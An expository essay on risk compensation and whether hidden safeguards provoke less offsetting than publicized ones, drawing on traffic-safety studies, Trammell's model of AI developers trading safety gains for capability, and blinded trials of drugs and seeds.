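# Whether hidden safeguards provoke less risk compensation than publicized ones

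## Risk compensation and the argument for unseen safeguards

Risk compensation is the tendency of people to take more risk when they feel better protected, which cancels part of the protection and sometimes all of it. A driver with better brakes may follow the car in front more closely, and a parent may leave the cap off a childproof medicine bottle. Economists often call this offsetting. Most of the research concerns road traffic. Here, a safeguard means any measure that lowers the chance or severity of harm from a product or system, such as a seat belt or a filter that stops an AI model from answering dangerous requests.

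The idea of risk compensation predates the term. Vrolix's (2006) review of the traffic literature, *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, quotes a 1938 paper in which Gibson and Crooks argued that more efficient brakes would not in themselves make driving safer. They wrote that the driver soon learns the new, shorter stopping distance and then keeps the same relative margin as before.

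The driver Gibson and Crooks describe responds to brakes he can feel working. If he did not know his brakes had improved, he would have no reason to drive differently, and the improvement would keep its full safety benefit. Some writers therefore infer that a safeguard works better when nobody notices it. This matters for AI because the companies that build AI systems choose, for each safeguard, whether to announce it, mention it in passing or keep quiet about it.

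### Compensation, homeostasis and moral hazard

*Perceived risk and risk compensation in the transport system* (Amundsen and Bjørnskau, 2003) defines risk compensation as behavioural adaptation to changes in perceived risk and safety. The word "perceived" is important because how safe a person believes an activity to be can change without a change in its actual safety, and vice versa.

Behavioural adaptation is a wider term than risk compensation. It covers every change of behaviour that a safety measure triggers, including changes for the better, so a cyclist who buys a helmet and then rides more cautiously has adapted without compensating. *Give PrEP a chance*, an article on drugs that prevent HIV infection, reserves the term "disinhibition" for people who have stopped restraining themselves, such as a drunk person who no longer cares about the danger. Someone who compensates still cares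 about the danger but accepts some perceived risk in exchange for a benefit.

Offsetting comes in degrees. Leonard Evans, a traffic-safety researcher, proposed a single number for it on his site Science Serving Society. He called it human behaviour feedback, *f*, and it works as follows:

actual change in safety = (1 + *f*) × change expected on engineering grounds

If people do not react at all, *f* is 0 and the device does what the engineers expected. If they react so strongly that the device has no effect, *f* is −1. If they offset only part of the benefit, *f* falls between 0 and −1. At −0.5, for example, a device that should cut deaths by 20 percent cuts them by 10 percent. *f* can also be below −1, when the device makes things worse, or above 0, when people become more careful. Evans preferred his neutral term because "risk compensation" suggests a narrower range of reactions than he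 found in the literature.

Gerald Wilde, a psychologist at Queen's University in Canada, made a much stronger claim, which he called risk homeostasis. He held that people have a target level of risk, the amount they will accept in return for the benefits of an activity. They compare it with the risk they perceive and adjust their behaviour until the two match. *Accident Models* (2011), in the ILO Encyclopaedia, compares this process to a thermostat. Draughts or a slow heater make a house's temperature fluctuate, but over time the average returns to the thermostat's setting. On this view, a cigarette half as deadly as today's would save no lives, because smokers willing to accept the same risk as before would smoke twice as many. Only measures that change the target, such as rewarding workers for having no accidents, would permanently reduce deaths and injuries.

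Wilde's favourite evidence was Sweden's switch from driving on the left to the right in 1967. Deaths and injuries fell sharply immediately after the switch, and Vrolix reports that they returned to their earlier levels over about a year. Wilde thought drivers had overestimated the danger and driven very carefully until they learned otherwise.

That reading weakens the case for hiding safeguards, because in Wilde's theory the accident rate affects how people perceive risk. If drivers underestimate how well a new measure protects them, accidents fall for a while, but then drivers notice that the roads are safer and become less careful. According to the ILO Encyclopaedia, a lasting gap between target risk and actual risk requires people to misjudge the risk consistently. So if Wilde is right, secrecy helps only temporarily unless something also keeps people from noticing the drop in accidents.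 The case for hiding safeguards is stronger under ordinary risk compensation, where people react to what they perceive but nothing pulls the accident rate back to a fixed level.

Writers have often used "risk homeostasis" and "risk compensation" interchangeably. In *Risk homeostasis hypothesis*, a rebuttal of Wilde, O'Neill and Williams quote him describing homeostasis as "also known as" risk compensation. The distinction matters because evidence can refute one without refuting the other. For example, Vrolix reports that Evans and Graham's 1991 study of American seat-belt laws rejected homeostasis but still found some signs of offsetting.

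The last neighbouring idea is moral hazard, a term from the economics of insurance for taking less care because someone else bears the loss. An insured driver may drive less carefully, or lock the car less often, because the insurer will pay and cannot watch what the driver does. Risk compensation is a response to protection that reduces the harm itself, as a seat belt does, whereas insurance only changes who pays for it. In AI, a company that checks a model's output less because its supplier has promised to pay for any damage would be an example of moral hazard. If the company checks less because it believes the supplier's filter catches the errors, that is risk compensation. Moral hazard also involves conduct that is hidden from the insurer, whereas an unseen safeguard is hidden from the person whose conduct might change.

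### Peltzman's claim and what became of it

The modern debate began with Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago. In 1975 he examined the safety rules the United States imposed on car makers in the 1960s, which covered seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, padded instrument panels and other equipment. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been 20 percent higher without these devices. Peltzman used accident data from 1947 to 1972 and concluded that this benefit had been almost entirely offset and that regulation had not reduced deaths. The rules saved some car occupants, but more pedestrians died and more accidents damaged property.

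He explained this with a model of rational choice. Drivers value safety, but they also value what he called driving intensity, meaning speed, thrills and the freedom to be a little reckless. Intensity is dangerous. A safety device makes it less so, and people usually choose more of something when its drawbacks shrink. The model does not determine how much more, so that question has to be answered with data. *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* (Winston, Maheshri and Mannering, 2006) works through the possibilities for an airbag. A driver may take the whole benefit as safety, take it all as faster driving, or split it, and could even choose to be less safe than before.

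Critics answered Peltzman quickly. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, contrasted his conclusion with earlier findings that belts and safer car designs substantially reduced occupant deaths. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offsetting in a longer series of data, but the rise in pedestrian and cyclist deaths was much too small to cancel the fall in occupant deaths from safer engineering. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with a richer data set and found little or no offsetting. Garbacz later reported offsetting in studies of seat-belt use in New Zealand and the United States, which suggests that these results depend heavily on the data and the form of the equation.

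Seat-belt laws became the standard test of risk compensation. A belt protects only the people inside the car, so if belted drivers grow careless, deaths should rise among pedestrians and cyclists. Several studies found this pattern. Harvey and Durbin estimated that after Britain's 1983 law, casualties among car drivers fell by 23 percent, while deaths rose by 7.8 percent among pedestrians and 13.4 percent among cyclists, though they did not rule out other causes. Evans and Graham estimated that American laws cut occupant deaths by about 8 percent. In states where police could fine an unbelted driver only after stopping the car for another offence, they found 8.7 percent more pedestrian deaths and 14.3 percent more cyclist deaths.

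Later studies with better methods have mostly failed to find risk compensation. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, found no significant support for it. Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, replicated that study, added 22 years of data and used estimators that allow a law's effect to vary between states and over time. Laws that let police stop a driver merely for not wearing a belt were associated with 5 to 9 percent fewer deaths among occupants. In the main estimates, deaths outside the car did not change detectably. A few alternative specifications gave different results. When Anderson and colleagues weighted states by population, three of four estimates showed more deaths outside the car after a state had tightened an existing belt law. A small offset is therefore hard to rule out, but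 a complete offset is inconsistent with the fall in occupant deaths and the lack of a detectable change in deaths outside the car.

The main finding that supports Peltzman comes from Winston and colleagues, who criticised the reliance on national or state totals. Careful drivers may be the first to buy safer cars, which would make the equipment look better than it is. The researchers followed 1,307 individual drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996, of whom 271 switched to a car with an airbag and 270 to one with antilock brakes. Safety-conscious drivers were more likely to have the equipment, and neither device had a statistically significant effect on collisions or injuries. The researchers took this to suggest that drivers had used the added safety to make faster trips.

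That conclusion goes somewhat further than the data. Winston and colleagues had no measurements of speed, so they inferred the offset from the lack of a detectable benefit. The sample also contained few serious accidents: 614 with property damage only, 16 with a possible injury and 16 with an evident injury or worse. With so few injuries, even a substantial benefit from airbags might not reach statistical significance.

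Evidence from outside traffic agrees with the recent belt studies. Behaviour Change by Design (2020), a research group at Cambridge, looked at the introduction of preventive HIV drugs and of vaccination against HPV, a sexually transmitted virus. Critics had argued that both would lead to more unprotected sex, but the group found no discernible risk compensation at the population level. It suggested that the idea of risk compensation may threaten public health more than the behaviour itself, because the idea discourages policymakers from adopting measures that work.

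Offsetting is usually partial and sometimes absent. This limits the value of secrecy, because hiding a safeguard can recover only the benefit that would be lost by publicizing it. Drivers fasten their seat belts by hand on every trip, so few safeguards are harder to overlook. If drivers barely offset even seat belts, hiding a safeguard may add little benefit.

### When people compensate

In a 2000 lecture on injury prevention, James Hedlund discussed why some safety measures provoke compensation and others don't. He said people may ["use up"](Hedlund) added safety by taking more risks.

 

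Hedlund named four factors that govern whether they do, and Vrolix gives a rule of thumb for each:

- **Visibility.** If road users do not easily notice a measure, they are unlikely to compensate for it.
- **Effect.** If a measure does not affect them, they will not compensate. It can affect them by making the task easier, by causing discomfort, by changing their attitude or by making them feel safer.
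- **Motivation.** Without a reason to change their behaviour, such as a wish to arrive sooner, they will not compensate.
- **Control.** They will not compensate if something tightly controls their behaviour. Driving leaves people a lot of freedom, because police enforce most traffic laws loosely.

Following any one of the rules is enough to prevent compensation. A safety manager who worries that workers will speed up behind a new machine guard could hide the guard, if that were possible, or fix the speed of the machine. If the speed is fixed, workers can see the guard and still be unable to speed up. Visibility matters most where people have both a motive to take more risk and the freedom to do it, and where nobody can easily change either.

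Rune Elvik, a Norwegian researcher, thought that the theories of compensation and homeostasis were too vague to test and put forward more specific hypotheses in 2004. He adapted them from Bjørnskau and Amundsen. In Vrolix's account, behavioural adaptation is more likely when:

1. people notice the measure easily;
2. they had already adapted to the risk that the measure reduces, as when drivers who slow down on a narrow road speed up after the authorities widen it;
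3. the engineering effect is large, for example a big gain in how far drivers can see;
4. the measure makes accidents less likely, as antilock brakes do, instead of making injuries less severe, as airbags do;
5. the likely material damage is small, which depends largely on the size of the vehicle;
6. people gain something by changing their behaviour.

Ease of notice is first on this list, but Elvik did not weight the factors, and several of them overlap. For instance, drivers notice a large engineering effect more easily than a small one. So when a conspicuous measure provokes compensation, its conspicuousness may be only part of the cause.

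Bjoernskau (1994), in *Hypotheses on risk compensation*, had already argued similarly that drivers need both a motive to adapt and the possibility of doing so. He added that drivers can adjust before a trip, during it, or through unconscious changes in speed and attention. If some adjustment is unconscious, people may respond to protection they could not name.

In *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, Gamble and Walker (2016) gave participants an eye tracker mounted on either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap and introduced the headgear purely as an eye tracker. Participants in helmets scored higher on laboratory measures of risk taking, although the helmet could not protect them from anything in the task. Gamble and Walker suggest that the helmet may have made wearers think of safety without realizing it. The experiment took place in a laboratory rather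 than on a road, and participants could easily have noticed that they were wearing a helmet. Still, the result suggests that withholding an explanation may not prevent risk compensation when people can see or feel the safeguard.

### What "hidden" means

Klebelsberg's model, which Vrolix describes, provides the most direct theoretical basis for hiding safeguards. It distinguishes objective (actual) safety from subjective (perceived) safety. Traffic becomes safer when objective safety rises more than subjective safety, and more dangerous when the reverse happens, as it may when better visibility at a junction encourages drivers to cross it faster. Hiding a safeguard is one way to keep perceived safety from rising as much as actual safety, but "hidden" can describe several quite different situations.

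A safeguard is hidden from a specified group of people if they don't know that it exists, whether it is operating in a given case, or how well it works. The definition must specify a group because someone always knows about the safeguard, at least the engineer who installed it. A publicized safeguard is one that people hear about in a way meant to reach them. Many safeguards fall between the two because their makers disclose them only where few people look. These can be described by their salience, which is how likely a person is to notice a safeguard and think of it when acting.

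An airbag has low salience, since it sits out of sight behind the steering wheel and a driver may go for years without thinking about it. But it is not hidden from the driver in the sense relevant to risk compensation, because the driver knows it exists. In the years that Winston and colleagues studied, before airbags became compulsory, some buyers chose cars because they had airbags. Drivers may well not know how effective an airbag is, but that need not make them careful. A driver who imagines that an airbag prevents nearly every death will feel safer than one who has read the engineers' early estimate of up to 40 percent. An airbag familiar to the driver can still be hidden from a passenger, who may not know whether an unfamiliar car has one on that side.

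Suppose that a bakery puts less salt in its bread and changes nothing on the front of the packet. The safeguard's existence, its operation in each slice and its effect on health are all hidden from customers, except any who compare the old and new figures in the nutrition table, if there is one. This comes closest to the kind of safeguard the argument for unseen safeguards is about. Some customers might still find the bread bland and add salt, which would undo part of the benefit. Keeping the recipe secret would not prevent this, but adding salt would not be risk compensation, because they would be responding to the taste and not to a belief about safety.

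The remaining case is a software filter in an AI system. The developer, the company that builds the model, describes the filter in a system card, the long document in which AI developers report a model's tests, risks and safeguards at release. The filter gives no notice when it acts. It might shorten an answer or send the request to a more cautious model, known as a fallback. The filter's existence is therefore disclosed, but it has little salience for anyone who has not read the system card. The user, the person who relies on the answer, cannot see when the filter has acted. The deployer, the organisation that has put the model into its own product, may be able to, depending on whether the developer passes on a record of what the filter did. Only people who have received the developer's test results and read them can know how well the filter works.

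The filter is publicized in general but hidden in individual cases. A user who has read the system card knows that some protection exists and may take less care as a result, but cannot tell which answers the filter has altered. Not disclosing individual alterations does not prevent risk compensation by a user who already trusts the filter. It can also make the user's judgement worse, since altered answers look the same as unaltered ones.

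### Other reasons for secrecy

Companies and governments keep safeguards quiet for reasons unrelated to offsetting, such as preventing evasion. A bank does not publish the exact rules it uses to flag suspicious payments, because criminals would arrange their payments to pass. These criminals want to defeat the safeguard, whereas someone who offsets relies on it. To prevent evasion, a company has to hide how the safeguard works and what triggers it. It can still announce that the safeguard exists, and may want to, because the announcement could deter some attempts.

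Protecting a trade secret requires a different kind of secrecy from preventing offsetting. A firm that wants to keep a design from its competitors must conceal the design, but has every reason to advertise the result. Such advertising makes customers feel safer, which the firm should avoid according to the argument from offsetting. A firm concerned about offsetting would not advertise the result, but it could publish the source code in an engineering journal, as long as customers did not end up thinking they were well protected.

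A company may have all of these motives at once, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell why it is keeping something secret. But a justification for one kind of secrecy does not extend to another. A company has good reason to withhold a filter's triggers if attackers would exploit them, but that does not justify hiding the filter's existence from ordinary users.

### The argument in four premises

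With these distinctions in place, the case for unseen safeguards runs as follows:

1. People offset safeguards according to perceived safety.
2. Hiding a safeguard keeps perceived safety lower than publicizing it would.
3. It is possible to keep the people who would offset unaware of the safeguard.
4. The harm that hiding avoids exceeds what concealment costs.

Therefore, those responsible for safeguards should keep them out of notice.

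The argument requires only partial offsetting, not Wilde's theory or Peltzman's complete offset, although weaker offsetting means less harm to weigh against the drawbacks of concealment. Torkel Bjørnskau said in the Norwegian Research Council's *Knowledge to improve safety in the transport sector* (2003) that most people tend to compensate for feeling safer by driving faster or paying less attention. The seat-belt studies give reason to doubt that this tendency is always large enough to matter.

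Even where people take less care because they feel safer, hidden safeguards may not provoke less risk compensation than publicized ones. Customers who hear nothing about a product's safeguards may assume they are good, in which case an honest description could lower their confidence. Hiding safeguards also helps only if they can be hidden from the people who would take less care. In Peltzman's account, drivers changed their behaviour and pedestrians were harmed, so hiding a car's safety equipment from pedestrians would have accomplished nothing. With an AI system, the person who takes less care might be a user who stops checking answers or a deployer who cuts back on human review. It might also be a developer who releases a model sooner because its filters seem good, and filters can't be hidden from the developer who built them.

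## A model of offsetting when perceived and actual safety differ

A small mathematical model can show what follows if the argument's first two premises, about perceived safety, are true, including whom the secrecy would harm. *Notes on risk compensation*, by the economist Philip Trammell (2024), contains a suitable model. Its running example is an AI developer deciding how capable a system to deploy when the system might cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. Trammell notes that the equations would also apply to anyone who deploys something that may go badly wrong. For a user, the choice would be how far to rely on a system's answers without checking them.

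### The developer's choice

People outside the developer's company first do some amount of safety work, S. The developer sees S and then chooses C, which stands for how capable the system is or how widely the developer deploys it. The developer has to choose second because it could not react to the safety work if it had already fixed C. Trammell also assumes that the developer does no safety work of its own. If it did, it might respond to outside work by doing less itself, which economists call crowding out and treat separately from risk compensation.

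The probability of avoiding catastrophe, which he calls survival, is:

P = exp(−C/S)

Here exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. With no capability, survival is certain. More capability lowers the probability of survival, and more safety work raises it. Only the ratio of capability to safety work matters, so doubling both leaves the probability unchanged.

A catastrophe has a utility of zero for the developer. If the system turns out to be safe, the developer's utility is C + k, where k is the value of life without the system relative to catastrophe. A positive k means that the developer would rather have no system than a catastrophe. C has an unusual unit: one more unit of capability is whatever increase brings the developer one more unit of utility when nothing goes wrong. Expected utility is survival multiplied by utility given survival:

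EU = exp(−C/S) × (C + k)

To find the best C, differentiate with respect to C and set the result to zero:

exp(−C/S) × [1 − (C + k)/S] = 0

The exponential is never zero, so the bracket must be. That gives C + k = S, or:

C = S − k

If S is no greater than k, the developer deploys nothing. Otherwise, substituting this choice into the survival formula gives P = exp(−(1 − k/S)). When k is zero, the probability of survival is exp(−1), about 0.37, however much safety work anyone does, because the developer offsets all of it with more capability. When k is positive, k/S shrinks as S grows, so more safety work lowers the probability of survival. Safety work raises it only when k is negative, which means the developer considers life without the system worse than catastrophe.

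Surprisingly, when k is positive, a rational developer keeps none of a safety gain. At the developer's best choice of C, the proportional gain in utility from a little more capability, 1/(C + k), equals the proportional loss in survival, 1/S. Doubling S halves the loss, so the developer expands until the gain has halved too, which happens when C + k has doubled. Since k stays fixed, C must more than double, so capability grows by a larger proportion than safety.

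### What changes when the developer doesn't know

The developer can only act on the safety it perceives. Let B be the amount of safety work it believes there has been, and put B in place of S in its choice, but leave the true S in the survival formula:

C = B − k

P = exp(−(B − k)/S)

Survival increases if only S rises and decreases if only B rises, so the equation expresses Klebelsberg's distinction between objective and subjective safety. Suppose k is 0.5 and safety work raises S from 1 to 2.

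| Case | True S | Believed S | Capability chosen | Survival | Developer's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the gain | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Developer knows of the gain | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.47 | 0.94 |
| Developer does not know | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Developer overrates the gain | 2 | 4 | 3.5 | 0.17 | 0.70 |
| Developer knows, but C cannot exceed 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

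If the developer's behaviour did not change, survival would rise from 0.61 to 0.78. But if the developer knows about the safety gain, survival falls to 0.47. This is about −1.8 on Evans's scale, which is more than a complete offset.

Partial secrecy can also help. Survival stays above its starting level as long as the developer believes S is less than 1.5, which means noticing less than half of the gain. A safeguard described in a document that the developer's managers only skim could meet that condition.

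### Trammell's result on misperception

In Trammell's model, a developer offsets even when it judges safety accurately, and misjudging safety need not change the direction of the effect. The direction stays the same if the developer gets the proportions right, meaning it believes that doubling S would let it double C at the same risk. S must also be high enough, as Trammell notes in a footnote, for the developer to deploy something under both the true risks and the believed ones.

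Suppose a developer always thinks there has been twice as much safety work as there has. It then chooses C = 2S − k. With k = 0.5, survival is 0.22 when S = 1 and 0.17 when S = 2. More safety work still lowers survival, as it did for the accurate developer, but from a much lower starting point. In the table, survival falls from 0.61 to the same 0.17, mostly because that developer started with a correct belief and became overconfident when it heard the news.

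The size of the offset depends on how strongly the developer's belief responds to a change in safety. Trammell considers a developer that perceives S as S raised to a power *z*. If *z* is above 1, the developer overreacts to improvements and offsets more than one that perceives S accurately. If *z* is below 1, it underreacts and offsets less. When S goes from 1 to 2, a *z* of 2 produces the belief of 4 in the table. A *z* of one half produces a belief of about 1.4, and survival rises from 0.61 to 0.63. As *z* approaches zero, the developer barely notices the gain, as with a hidden safeguard.

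Trammell concludes that, other things being equal, people who want to reduce risk should prefer safety work that is ["perceived to lower risk by less than it does"](Trammell). The extreme version would be to raise S in secret, although he adds that a developer presumably has to know of a safety method to use it.

 The advice rests on an assumption that he states openly, which is that the only goal is to maximise the probability of survival.

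### Who gains and who loses from concealment

The developer in the model values other things besides survival. When it knows of the gain, it runs a greater risk of catastrophe but is still better off by its own standards, with an expected utility of 0.94 against 0.78 when it doesn't know. Concealment therefore lowers its expected utility by about a sixth. For any belief B, the developer's true expected utility is B × exp(−(B − k)/S), which is highest when B equals S and lower when the developer is too cautious or too confident.

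If nobody else is affected, hiding a safeguard only denies people a benefit they would rationally use. A climber who doesn't know that her new rope is stronger keeps to easier routes. She is safer, but she misses climbs she would have thought worth the danger. Trammell makes the related point that if aircraft were still as likely to crash as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and fewer planes would crash. If later improvements had somehow stayed secret from everyone, there would likewise have been fewer crashes, but almost no aviation.

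The case for hiding safeguards is stronger when the harm falls on other people. Suppose outsiders gain as much from capability as the developer does but have more to lose, so that their k is higher than 0.5. In the worked example, they do better under concealment if their k is above about 1.04. If it is above about 3, they would even prefer no safety work to safety work that the developer knows about. Outsiders who gain nothing from the system care only about survival, so they always prefer concealment. They are like Peltzman's pedestrians, who bear the danger of faster driving but get none of the benefit.

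Competition between AI companies can create the same conflict. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models companies that each gain from arriving first but bear only part of the danger their speed adds. Even a company that judged the danger perfectly would then offset more than is good for everyone else.

Hiding a safeguard can also be better for the developer itself, if the news would make it badly overconfident. In the table, a developer that believes S is 4 has an expected utility of 0.70, compared with 0.78 if it knows nothing. Ignorance is better for the developer only if the announcement would make it believe that S is above about 3.5, when S is actually 2. People don't always overestimate safety this much. Viscusi and Cavallo (1994), in *The Effect of Product Safety Regulation on Safety Precautions*, had 200 people try cigarette lighters with a child-resistant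 feature. The participants thought the lighters were safer, but there was no clear evidence that they overrated the improvement.

Even when a developer is overconfident, correcting the belief is an alternative to hiding the safeguard. Lowering B from 4 to 2 raises survival from 0.17 to 0.47 and the developer's expected utility from 0.70 to 0.94. Wei Dai's post *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) argues that company leaders hold back a system while problems they can understand remain unsolved, so solving only those problems brings deployment forward and leaves less time for the obscure ones. In the model's terms, B rises by more than S. Dai mainly recommends making the obscure problems easier to see. This is similar to correcting the belief, since it would lower perceived safety by giving leaders more information. Several commenters doubted that leaders would wait for any problem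 to be solved.

The benefit of correcting misperceptions of safety depends on why developers and outsiders disagree. One commenter on Trammell's post thought that AI developers and safety researchers want similar things and mostly disagree about how large the risk is. Trammell thought that their preferences do differ, but accepted that disagreement about the risk could matter more. Better evidence can settle a disagreement about risk, but it can't make a developer care about losses that fall on others. The case for concealment, or for a rule that binds the developer, is therefore stronger when preferences differ.

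### How much room there is to take more risk

Backfiring occurs in the example only if capability is free to grow. In the last row of the table, C cannot exceed 0.5, and survival rises to 0.78 even though the developer is fully informed. If the limit were 1, the developer would expand to 1 and survival would stay at 0.61, a complete offset. Limits between 0.5 and 1 produce a partial offset, and with limits above 1 survival falls. The limit could be a rule or the point beyond which more capability would bring the developer no benefit, even if safety were no concern.

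Trammell uses this to explain why offsetting varies between activities. Flying an airliner as recklessly as possible would save passengers only a few minutes and a little money, so airlines have hardly any reason to respond to a safety gain by flying more recklessly. In NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series, driving slightly faster can win the race, and he reports especially strong evidence of compensation there. Ordinary drivers fall somewhere between the two, which is compatible with the later seat-belt studies.

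When capability has a limit, the effect of safety work on survival can be U-shaped. Suppose the limit is 1.5 and k is still 0.5. Survival is certain while S is at or below 0.5, because the developer deploys nothing. It falls to 0.61 when S is 1 and to 0.47 when S is 2, where capability reaches its limit. More safety work then raises survival, but it doesn't return to 0.61 until S reaches 3. Hiding a safety gain is therefore useful while S is between 0.5 and 2, but has no benefit once capability has reached its limit. Trammell credits *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) with an informal discussion of risk compensation in AI, under the name "the dangerous valley problem".

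Trammell recognises that the sharp turn at the bottom is an artefact of the simple limit. He finds it more plausible that a safety gain always induces at least a little extra risk. He also thinks offsetting is usually partial in practice, partly because people take time to react. In 2024, he judged that safety concerns were not yet making AI developers do much less than they otherwise would, and he expected offsetting to grow once systems could bring enormous benefits at a large risk.

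The effect of a safeguard also depends on which systems it protects. Suppose that the safety work doubles S only for systems with a C of up to 0.5 and does nothing for more capable ones. The developer knows this and stays at 0.5, because a more capable system would lose the protection. Survival is 0.78, the same as when the safety work is concealed. Trammell therefore recommends work that helps systems already on their way to deployment more than it helps systems that developers are holding back for fear of an accident.

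### Other formulas and more than one developer

Trammell chose exp(−C/S) because it is easy to differentiate, but the size of the offset depends heavily on that choice. In a reply to a commenter, he mentions another formula, P = 1 − C²/S, in which risk starts very low and then climbs faster as C increases. With k at 0.5 and S rising from 1 to 2, survival falls from 0.81 to 0.78 if the developer knows about the increase and rises to 0.91 if it doesn't. The cases rank as they did before, and the developer is again better off knowing, but the fall in survival when it knows is about 3 percentage points instead of 13.

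In some models, hiding a safety gain from a developer with accurate beliefs has no benefit. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes a model by Joe Carlsmith in which deployment is safe if, and only if, a system's capability is below a threshold called the safety range. Safety research raises the threshold. A developer that knew the exact threshold could safely advance to just below it, so hiding a rise from that developer would save no lives and would forgo the extra capability. The danger arises when a developer overestimates the threshold, so accurate information is itself a protection. Concealing a true safety gain from a developer with accurate beliefs can improve survival only if risk rises gradually with capability, as it does in Trammell's formulas.

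The model also has a single developer. A company with rivals may trade a safety gain for higher performance to stay ahead. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* presents a model of competing firms in which this trade can cancel the whole benefit of a safety breakthrough. Firms already near the limit of achievable performance can't make the trade, so in their case the breakthrough reduces risk, which matches Trammell's result about limits. Total risk rises in the competitive model only if the safety improvement works at every level of performance and the model uses a particular formula to determine who wins the race. Modeling Cooperation considers that combination highly unlikely in practice, whereas Trammell thinks more than complete offsetting is a possibility to take very seriously.

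Hiding a safeguard can also affect competition between rivals. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states racing to deploy a dangerous military technology. When states learn how capable their rivals are, those that find they are far apart compete less, while those that find they are close drastically reduce safety to win. The model covers information about capability, not safeguards, but a safeguard that lets a company deploy sooner also affects its position in the race. If such a safeguard is hidden from one company but known to its rival, the rival could take the lead.

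The numbers in the worked example are illustrative because S has no agreed unit. Gan (2026) notes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe. Without such a measurement, it is hard to tell whether a developer overrates its safeguards, and therefore whether hiding an improvement from it would prevent a mistake or a sound decision.

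## Experiments that change only what people are told

In Trammell's model, people act on the safety they perceive. The most direct way to test this assumption is to give two groups the same protection, tell them different things about it and see whether they behave differently. This is hard to do with cars, because drivers can see their belts and feel their brakes, but easier with food, seeds and pills, where the ingredient that matters is invisible.

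### What blinded and open trials measure

In a blinded trial, participants do not know whether they have received the real treatment or a placebo, an inactive copy. Both groups have the same expectations and on average behave alike, so any difference in results comes from the treatment itself. Medical researchers value the design for removing the influence of behaviour, but a study of risk compensation needs that influence. *Statistical issues in trials of preexposure prophylaxis* points out that the standard comparisons in a placebo-controlled trial, either between groups or within one group over time, cannot assess risk compensation.

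In an open trial, participants know what they have received, so the result combines the effect of the treatment with the effect of whatever they do because of that knowledge.

Chassang, Snowberg and colleagues (2015), in *Accounting for Behavior in Treatment Effects*, show how to separate the two. They write a person's outcome as:

outcome = α + τ × T + b(p) × B + τ × b(p) × I + error

Here α is the outcome with no treatment and no change in behaviour, and τ is 1 for people who get the treatment and 0 for everyone else. Participants are told that their probability of treatment is p, and b(p) is how much this changes their behaviour, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). T is the effect of the treatment alone, B is the effect of the changed behaviour alone, and I is any further effect of combining them.

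Suppose that a device prevents 40 percent of accidents however people behave, and that people who expect to have it become careless enough to cause 20 percent more. In a population that would otherwise have 100 accidents, there are four possible results:

| | People do not expect to have the device | People expect to have the device |
|---|---|---|
| Without the device | 100 | 120 |
| With the device | 60 | 72 |

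In the formula, α is 100, T is −40, B is +20 and I is −8, because the device prevents 48 accidents among careless people instead of 40. An open trial compares people who know they don't have the device (100) with people who know they do (72), so it measures a reduction of 28 percent, which is an *f* of −0.3 on Evans's scale. A blinded trial measures a reduction of 40 percent in either column, and its organisers would not notice that confident people have more accidents. Hiding the device could prevent at most 12 accidents, the difference between 72 and 60.

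Chassang and colleagues propose a "two-by-two" blind trial to fill in all four cells. Researchers randomly assign participants a high or low chance of treatment, tell them which chance they have, and run an ordinary blinded trial within each group. People on placebo in the two groups differ only in what they expect, so comparing them isolates the effect of belief. This comparison raises an ethical problem when the activity is dangerous, because the researchers would be making unprotected people feel protected.

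Nobody had run such a trial when Chassang and colleagues wrote, so they pooled six blinded trials of two antidepressants in which the chance of getting the drug ranged from 50 to 70 percent. Participants with a higher chance were less likely to drop out, whether or not they were taking the drug. In the imipramine trials, even people on placebo improved by 5.1 points more on a 40-point depression scale when their chance was higher. In the paroxetine trials, a higher chance made no difference to people on placebo but increased the drug's effect by 3.4 points. The trials had different patients, so the chance of getting the drug may not explain these differences, and Chassang and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive. If they are right, a fairly small change in what people expect is enough to change what they do.

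### Farmers who did not know their seed

In *Behavioral Responses and the Impact of New Agricultural Technologies*, Bulte, Beekman and colleagues (2014) ran an open trial and a blinded trial side by side. They randomly divided 583 farming households in Tanzania into four groups and gave each household cowpea seed of either a modern or a traditional variety. Farmers in the open trial knew which variety they had, but in the blinded trial neither the farmers nor the people handing out the seed knew. The two varieties looked alike, and the researchers dusted both with the same purple powder. When they received the seed, 96 percent of the farmers in the blinded trial said they could not tell which variety it was.

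The average harvests were:

| | Farmers knew the variety | Farmers did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Modern seed | 9.9 kg | 9.9 kg |
| Traditional seed | 7.2 kg | 9.4 kg |

The modern seed did much better than the traditional seed in the open trial, but the two did almost equally well in the blinded trial. Most of the apparent advantage arose because farmers who knew they had the traditional seed put less into growing it. They planted it on smaller plots, averaging 284 square metres compared with 349 in the blinded trial. But plot size, soil quality, labour and the other measured inputs explained little of the gap, so most of the change in behaviour went unmeasured.

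The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. Harvest figures are missing for 260 of the 583 households, mostly because the farmers never planted the seed. The difference between informed and uninformed farmers with traditional seed is of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.06, meaning chance alone would produce a gap this large about 6 times in 100). When Bulte and colleagues counted households that had not planted or harvested as having harvested nothing, the gap was no longer significant.

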